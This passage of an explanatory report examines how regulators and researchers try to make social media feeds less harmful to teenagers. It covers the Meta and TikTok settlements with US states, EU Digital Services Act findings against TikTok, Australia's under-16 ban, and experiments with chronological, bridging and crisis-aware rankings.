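| Night-time block for under-18s | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| Total paid to the states over ten years | $12 billion | About $17 billion |

The time limit and the night-time block are on by default and only a parent can lift them, so they are much stricter than TikTok's one-hour prompt, which teenagers could dismiss. Meta must also block notifications to under-18s overnight and during school hours, hide the number of likes from them, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

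The settlement does less about the ranking. Teenagers will be able to switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalised, but it won't be the default. Infinite scroll stays, as Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Katharina Kopp of the Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, argued more broadly in the group's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that Meta will still make nearly all its money by selling young people's attention to advertisers. This is true, but a two-hour limit reduces how much of that attention Meta can sell.

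An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, with access to its staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. The auditor can take concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorney general offices. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, though the auditor's recommendations don't bind the company. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Outside researchers may never see the data from these audits, which could be the best yet on how design changes affect teenagers.

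Arturo Béjar, who testified at the trial, wants "effectiveness obligations" that would require Meta to show that its changes gave substantially better results than its earlier ones. Without them, a company could add every feature on the list and leave teenagers no better off.

### Who signed, and who did not

Accounts differ on how many attorneys general joined the Meta settlement. Bansal and Hendrix counted 52 on the day, while California's announcement gave 51, which matches the names it lists: 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) gave the same breakdown. Law360 mentioned only 29 states, probably because it counted those with claims before the federal judge. Tennessee, which had sued Meta separately in its own courts, also joined the settlement.

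Texas, Florida and New Mexico did not join the other states' settlement with Meta. Texas settled separately for $1 billion. Florida is still suing Meta, and its attorney general accused the others of settling for "peanuts" (Keller, 2026, *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*).

New Mexico took Meta to trial mainly over claims that it exposed children to sexual predators and misled the public about the danger. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe ordered $375 million in penalties. New Mexico later won a $25 billion judgment against Meta, but that was in a data privacy case linked to the Cambridge Analytica scandal and did not concern the effects of feeds on children.

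### TikTok's deal with Alabama

TikTok settled with Alabama about a month after Meta's deal. It will pay the state $116.2 million, close to the $117.1 million Alabama got from Meta. If enough other attorneys general also settle with TikTok, Alabama will receive another $183.8 million, for a total of $300 million.

Both settlements give state officials a financial reason to bring in other parties. Meta pays more if its competitors accept restrictions, while TikTok pays Alabama more if other states drop their cases. Parts of the TikTok agreement copy the wording of Meta's, but Keller, a specialist in internet law, considers its product commitments "pretty weak" by comparison. A state that relied on the similar wording could give up its claims for less protection than it expected.

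If other states accept TikTok's weaker terms, Meta may never have to impose the one-hour limit, because that requirement depends on its rivals having "substantively equivalent" obligations. The states could then receive less money from Meta, and teenagers could have looser limits on Instagram.

### Europe's approach to risk

The European Union regulates feeds before anyone proves an injury. Its Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and three of its articles matter most for recommender systems:

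- Article 34 requires a platform to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks that its design and algorithms create. These include risks to children, public health, elections, and people's physical and mental wellbeing.
- Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing the recommender system.
- Article 38 requires at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests.

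Article 38 doesn't require the alternative feed to be chronological, nor does it require platforms to make it the default. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so it can still favour the videos that other users engage with most.

The European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, has already forced TikTok to drop a rewards programme. In 2024 TikTok Lite, a version of the app available in France and Spain, gave users points for watching videos and liking posts, and let them exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. After the Commission opened a case over possible addiction, TikTok withdrew the programme across the EU and made a binding promise not to bring it back.

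In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law through its main app's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender system. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission also thought that TikTok's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents.

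The Commission wants TikTok to change its basic design, for example by switching off infinite scroll "over time", adding effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system. TikTok rejected the findings.

Part of the Commission's case relies on the claim that constant rewards put users' brains into "autopilot mode", which brain research does not fully support. Its criticism of TikTok's risk assessment is stronger, because TikTok can count how many 13-year-olds are watching at 2am without relying on a theory of addiction.

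On 6 November the Commission issued further preliminary findings, about rabbit holes on TikTok. It objected that the "For You" feed recommends more of whatever someone interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* names children and vulnerable adults as most at risk. TikTok disputes the findings. They match what audit accounts have recorded, though the audits measured exposure rather than harm. This limitation matters less for the Commission than for an American plaintiff, because the Commission has to show that TikTok handled a risk badly, not that a particular person became ill.

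TikTok has the right to see the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision on either set of findings. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The process can be slow, and fines can be much smaller than the maximum. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, about 17 months after its preliminary findings, for faults that included misleading blue check marks.

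### Australia's age limit

Australia has gone further than Europe, passing a law in November 2024 aimed at keeping children off the platforms. According to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), the belief that a ban will protect children rests partly on a government-commissioned study, which found that 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media and about 70% of those users had seen harmful content.

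Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considers that the law covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalties. Companies could initially be fined up to A$49.5 million, and in June 2026 the government announced that it would double the maximum to A$99 million.

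The government says companies have removed more than 5 million accounts, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). This is a count of accounts rather than children, and one child may have had accounts on five platforms or opened a new one after losing the old.

Surveys of children show a smaller change. For eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), researchers questioned the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, shortly before the law took effect and again about three months after:

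| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Said children without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Had a parent who did not know they had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but the share who used the platforms fell by only about a twentieth. Children can watch many videos without logging in, or use a parent's or friend's account. The survey had no comparison group, so other changes could have affected the results. The children were also a few months older the second time. Older children are more likely to have accounts, so the law may have had a somewhat larger effect than the table suggests.

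About half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. Another 18% said it had estimated their age wrongly, and 37% had given their age as 16 or over. These answers suggest that many children could get around the law without a sophisticated method. In the separate University of Newcastle study reported by Xinhua, about two-thirds of adolescents had come across an age check, and between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds.

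The most promising result is the change in what children think their friends do. Many students who wished Instagram didn't exist said they stayed because they feared missing out, and a law that applies to everyone can weaken that reason when one family's rule can't. So far, children's beliefs about their friends' use have changed more than use itself. That change in belief could grow if platforms enforce the limit, or fade if children notice that their friends never left.

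Most children (65%) said the law had made no difference to them, and the survey found little or no change in wellbeing. Most of the children hadn't left social media, so this doesn't show that leaving has no benefits. eSafety also found that children were using messaging apps and online games more often. The share using Pinterest, which was outside the restrictions, rose from 17% to 22%.

### Speech

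Reddit and a libertarian advocacy group have asked Australia's High Court to strike down the country's social media ban for teenagers. At a hearing in November 2026, Reddit's lawyer called the ban a "profound restriction on political debate" (AsiaOne, *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court*, 2026). The government replied that the ban was a modest measure to reduce harm (The Express Tribune, *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step*, 2026).

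Whether the burden is "modest" matters because Australia's constitution implies only a freedom of political communication, not a general right to free speech, and a law may limit that freedom if the burden is proportionate to a legitimate aim. Under-16s can still read much of Reddit without an account, which helps the government's case. But they can't post, so a 15-year-old who wants to argue about climate policy loses more than one who only reads.

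American states might not be able to pass such a law. Keller argues that the settlements let officials obtain rules that a legislature could not constitutionally impose. The officials and companies negotiated in private, and affected users, including children, had no real chance to object.

Meta chose to settle and a federal judge approved the terms, but that protects Meta's rights better than those of a 17-year-old whose parents refuse to lift the time limit. However, the settlement doesn't ban any opinion, and the chronological feed is optional. Limits on time and notifications also interfere less with speech than rules about which posts a feed may recommend.

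### Privacy

To identify children, a platform has to check adults too. Meta has a year to sort its users into under-13s, teenagers and adults, and platforms in Australia have to separate under-16s from everyone else. The checks may involve a photograph, an identity document or an estimate based on behaviour.

Even accurate age-checking software will wrongly restrict many adults when most users are adults. Suppose 100 of a platform's 1,000 users are under 18, and the software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will restrict 95 of the minors and miss five, but it will also restrict 45 of the 900 adults. Nearly a third of the 140 people it restricts will therefore be adults, who may have to show identification to get their accounts back.

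A platform can reduce the risk by deleting documents after each check, or by using an outside company that tells it only whether someone is old enough. Some risk remains with either method, because users have to trust that the documents have been deleted. Platforms that rank by engagement already hold detailed records of behaviour, so estimating age from those records may reveal less new information than asking for a passport.

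### Competition

If only one platform limits teenagers to two hours, they can spend more time on another. The rise in Pinterest use in Australia may be an example. Making Meta's stricter terms depend on what its rivals do addresses this problem, because Meta risks losing fewer teenagers to TikTok if TikTok has the same limit.

Keller found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose particular rules on its competitors. The states now stand to gain about $5 billion if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept terms that Meta helped to write, even if other terms would suit those apps better. A law that applied to every platform would not create this conflict of interest, but Congress hasn't passed one, and such a law would face the First Amendment objections that the settlements avoid.

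### Leaving it to parents

Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, told Bansal and Hendrix, "We shouldn't have to rely on parents policing their kids." She would rather change the default algorithms that keep children from leaving. The European Commission similarly criticised TikTok's parental controls.

The criticism applies to tools that parents have to find and switch on, but less to Meta's new limits, which are strict by default. The limits will still cause arguments in many homes, because a teenager who wants more time now has to persuade a parent rather than dismiss a prompt. They also work only if the platform knows the user's age and the child has no second account.

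Australia's law puts the legal duty on companies, not parents. Two-thirds of parents supported it both before it began and three months later. But by then, a third of children had a parent who didn't know they had recently used social media, up from less than a quarter. Some of those children may have been hiding their use because of the ban, which could make them slower to tell a parent if something went wrong online.

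## Which changes to a feed reduce harm, and what do they cost?

Meta's settlement lets teenagers choose a chronological feed, the simplest alternative to engagement-optimised ranking. People given one tend to use the app less. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines public and leaked results with the experience of staff from seven large platforms. In one Facebook test, time on the platform had fallen by 3% after ten days of a nearly chronological feed and was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election experiment by Guess and colleagues, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

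Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters in Australia that removing the algorithmic feed would make the app less engaging (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*). He is probably right, but users lose out only if they valued the time they would have spent on it. Someone who had been scrolling more than they wanted to may be better off.

Chronological feeds can also lower the quality of what people see. Moehring and colleagues point out that these feeds reward spam, because a shop that posts 20 times a day gets 20 times as many places in the feed as a friend who posts once. In the 2020 experiment, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Twitter's chronological group saw about 8% more borderline abuse.

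The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues found more anger and hostility in the ranked feed, which seems to conflict with these results. Ranked feeds combine engagement predictions with rules against low-quality posts. Switching to a chronological feed weakens both, so the result depends on which had the larger effect.

### Buttons and written requests

Users can also correct a ranked feed themselves. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) tested this with automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. The button had little effect on the recommendations beside videos, and 44% of the people surveyed didn't know it existed.

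On most platforms, no more than a few per cent of users use any control other than following accounts. Defaults matter far more. According to an internal Meta document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

Even when few people use buttons such as "hide post", their clicks can improve other people's feeds. When Facebook used such signals to predict what others would dislike, viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. However, organised groups could use the same buttons to bury posts they oppose.

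Buttons are also crude. *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that "Not interested" can make a subject disappear for good when the user only wanted a break from it. Someone going through a divorce, for example, might want a month without wedding videos. Threads now lets people ask for more or less of a topic for one, three or seven days, according to Сизов's *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* ("The next step in the evolution of social networks", 2026). Bell's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026) reports that Instagram brought similar topic controls to its main feed in June 2026, but users can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow.

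Language models can build a whole feed from a written description. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tested this with 400 people and real posts from Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. Everyone first described the feed they wanted. An AI system then interviewed some of them about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it, and what would make a post useful or unwelcome.

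After the interview, 48% preferred the new feed to the one built from their first description, 29% preferred the earlier feed, and 23% had no preference. People who revised their descriptions without an interviewer were split almost evenly. Popowski and colleagues think people struggle because they don't foresee the choices involved, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a light-hearted feed.

A related tool, *PILOT* (2025), lets people write rules for their feeds and explains why each post appears. Both tools take more effort to use than a button that most people never press.

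### Surveys and quality scores

Platforms can also improve the default feed by ranking posts partly by how they predict users would answer survey questions about them, as Meta does with Facebook Reels. Five of the seven platforms that Cunningham and colleagues consulted already used such surveys. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether people would call them "worth your time" cut views of misinformation by 12%.

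The predictions are weak, however. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers. Answers also depend on how the question is worded, so a company can look for a question that supports what it already wanted to do. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

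Quality scores rate the post itself, for example by estimating whether it is clickbait. Facebook stopped using several of these scores to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

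A company that ran either test for only a few weeks would have concluded that low-quality posts were good for business. But these are selected examples, and platforms have published few others.

### Limits on repeated themes

A platform can also limit how much of the feed one subject takes up. In the simplified model of a user who watches sad videos for twice as long as other videos, sad videos rose from 5% to 63% of the feed in five sessions. A 20% limit would take effect in the third session and keep their share at that level.

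*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback from users to keep the expected share of unwanted items below a chosen level. In tests on recorded data, it reduced users' exposure to them. But someone who lingers on despairing videos may never report one, so a limit based on complaints could miss the people who most need it.

The platform also has to consider how exposure is distributed among users, not just the average. If 95 users see one harmful video a day and five see 40 each, removing the single video from the 95 would cut total exposure by about a third without helping the other five. Cunningham and colleagues mention a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

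The main drawback of limiting videos on one subject is that it also restricts people who have a good reason to watch many of them, such as someone following others' recovery from an eating disorder. The platform must also be able to recognise the subject, which is hard when each video looks harmless by itself.

### Bridging and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Bridging ranks posts higher when people on opposing sides value them. Suppose Republicans rate post A at 5 out of 5 and Democrats rate it at 2, while Republicans rate post B at 3 and Democrats rate it at 4. Both posts average 3.5. A bridging system that scores each post by its lower rating gives A a 2 and B a 3, so it puts B first. X uses a similar principle to choose which Community Notes to display.

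In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested bridging and related ideas. They compared five new ranking designs, three chosen from a competition they held and two of their own, with the platforms' usual feeds. American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankings or to the usual feeds. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election, and 9,386 people kept the extension for at least a week.

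The first two rankings used software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to raise posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The second also lowered insults and moral outrage. The other three replaced political posts or added news. An asterisk marks a result that would have less than a 5% probability if the ranking had no effect:

| Ranking | Affective polarization (s.d.) | Reported experiences (s.d.) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
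|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Raise constructive posts, lower hostile ones | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Show political posts that challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Show political posts that both parties should value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add news from reliable, politically varied outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

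Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (confidence interval roughly 0.003 to 0.051). The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points, from an average of 40. People seemed to warm slightly towards the other party and cool slightly towards their own, by similar amounts. The ten-day experiment by Piccardi and colleagues produced an effect of about 2 points.

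Stray and colleagues report that the five rankings together cut daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. These figures nearly match the combined results for the first two rankings alone. Simple averages of all five would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X, so the published figures may leave out the other three rankings.

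The increase on X still suggests that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best at holding attention. Use of X rose under four of the five rankings, though the evidence was clear for only two. Some of the extra time may have come from Facebook and Reddit.

Reported experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the rankings that added news and challenged stereotypes. News can be upsetting, and so can posts that contradict one's views. Wellbeing and support for political violence did not change. Even the people shown extra news did no better on questions about current events.

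The fourth ranking comes closest to the definition of bridging, but it had no clear effect on polarization and reduced use of X by half a minute a day. A language model estimated what an average Republican and an average Democrat would think of each post, and the researchers did not systematically check its ratings. The lack of a clear effect could be due to poor ratings, a flaw in the idea of bridging, or chance.

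The finding on polarization is promising but uncertain. It was one of about ten main outcomes, which makes a false positive more likely, and only 3,739 people completed the final survey, after three to four months of the new rankings. But the effect of changing the whole platform might be larger, because the extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Creators would also adapt to the new ranking, perhaps by posting less hostile material or by learning to imitate a constructive tone.

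### Changing the feed for someone in crisis

Most of these remedies treat users alike. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose RankAid, which changes the ranking more as a user's condition worsens. It adjusts the score of each item as follows:

new score = r − (α × v × ρ) + (β × v × τ), or zero if the result is negative

Here r is the item's predicted relevance, v is the user's vulnerability from 0 (stable) to 1 (extreme crisis), ρ is the item's risk and τ is its therapeutic value. The platform chooses α and β, which set the strength of the penalty and the boost.

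With α and β both at 0.2, take a bleak film with a relevance of 0.60, a risk of 0.8 and a therapeutic value of 0.2. A comforting film has a relevance of 0.45, a risk of 0.1 and a therapeutic value of 0.8. For a stable user, v is 0 and the bleak film leads by 0.60 to 0.45. For a user in extreme crisis, the scores are:

bleak film = 0.60 − 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.48

comforting film = 0.45 − 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.59

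Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues tested RankAid only in a simulation, using a public set of film ratings. A language model told to act as a clinical psychologist labelled 18% of the films harmful and 48% therapeutic. As simulated vulnerability rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful films in the top ten fell from 9.2% to zero, and the share of therapeutic ones rose from 53% to 97%. A standard measure of how well the ranking matched users' tastes fell by almost a third, from 0.220 to 0.150, though the paper describes this drop as slight.

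The simulation shows that the formula works as its designers intended, but it doesn't show whether the formula would help anyone. No one in the study was in crisis, and the same AI labels both guided the ranking and measured its success. A feed that is 97% uplifting could also feel dismissive. Jamie and colleagues counted "toxic positivity" as potentially harmful content in their TikTok audit.

RankAid also takes each user's vulnerability score as given. A real platform would have to estimate the score and keep it up to date, perhaps from the user's posts, searches and viewing. RankAid can therefore protect a depressed person only if the platform guesses at their mental health, even though an engagement-optimised feed can harm them without any information about their mood.

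Many of the software's guesses about who is in crisis would be wrong. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 users are in crisis, and the software detects nine of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would wrongly flag about 50 people, more than five for each person it correctly identified. A gentler feed would do most of them little harm, but a stored record of their supposed mental state could do much more if it leaked or if advertisers could use it. Limiting repeated themes for everyone avoids this problem, though it can't adapt to each person.

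### Pauses and time limits

Pauses and time limits reduce scrolling time but don't change what people see. Their effects vary widely. TikTok's prompt is easy to dismiss, while a Danish app cut young people's social media use by 40%. A reduction that large would cost a platform a lot of advertising revenue, so companies have little reason to adopt such a change voluntarily.

Limits can also have drawbacks for users. A limit on a whole app blocks conversations with friends as well as videos, and users spend some of the time saved on other apps. A shorter session also doesn't change the mix of videos, so someone who sees mostly despairing ones will still do so.

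### Longer tests

Moehring and colleagues want platforms to judge changes to their feeds over at least a year. Each platform would keep a holdout group, a random set of users whose feed stays unchanged while everyone else gets the year's changes. It would publish how many people in each group still used the app daily after one, six and 12 months, along with surveys of their experiences and measures such as wellbeing.

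An independent auditor would check the results, because a platform could make its new feed look good by neglecting the old one. The proposal also lets platforms give the holdout group any changes designed only to prevent immediate harm. Without that exception, the holdout group could miss out on such protections, as TikTok's control group did with protections against repeated harmful subjects.

Large samples would be essential. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 requires about 6,300 survey respondents in each group, and an effect of 0.01 would require about 157,000. Few academic teams could recruit that many people, but a large platform could.

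A holdout test would still miss any harm that last year's feed and this year's have in common. If both feeds keep teenagers awake until 2am, the groups will look the same. Platforms would need a third group with a substantially different feed to detect that harm.

### Who decides what is good for users?

Letting users choose what their feed promotes respects their wishes, but most will keep the default. Moehring and colleagues would base the default on long-term value to users, judged from explicit preferences, surveys, or small groups that discuss the question in depth. If a platform didn't know what was valuable to minors, it would have to give them a feed that isn't personalised. That would protect some teenagers but make it harder for isolated ones to find people like themselves.

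Few users would object to less clickbait, but making partisans feel warmer towards each other is a political goal and harder to defend. A person who believes that the other party threatens their rights may not want a feed designed to soften that view. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it, but their software still had to classify posts as constructive or not.

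One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works". Platforms can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, for example, but raising general wellbeing is much harder. Narrow goals are also easier to justify to users who disagree about what makes a good feed.
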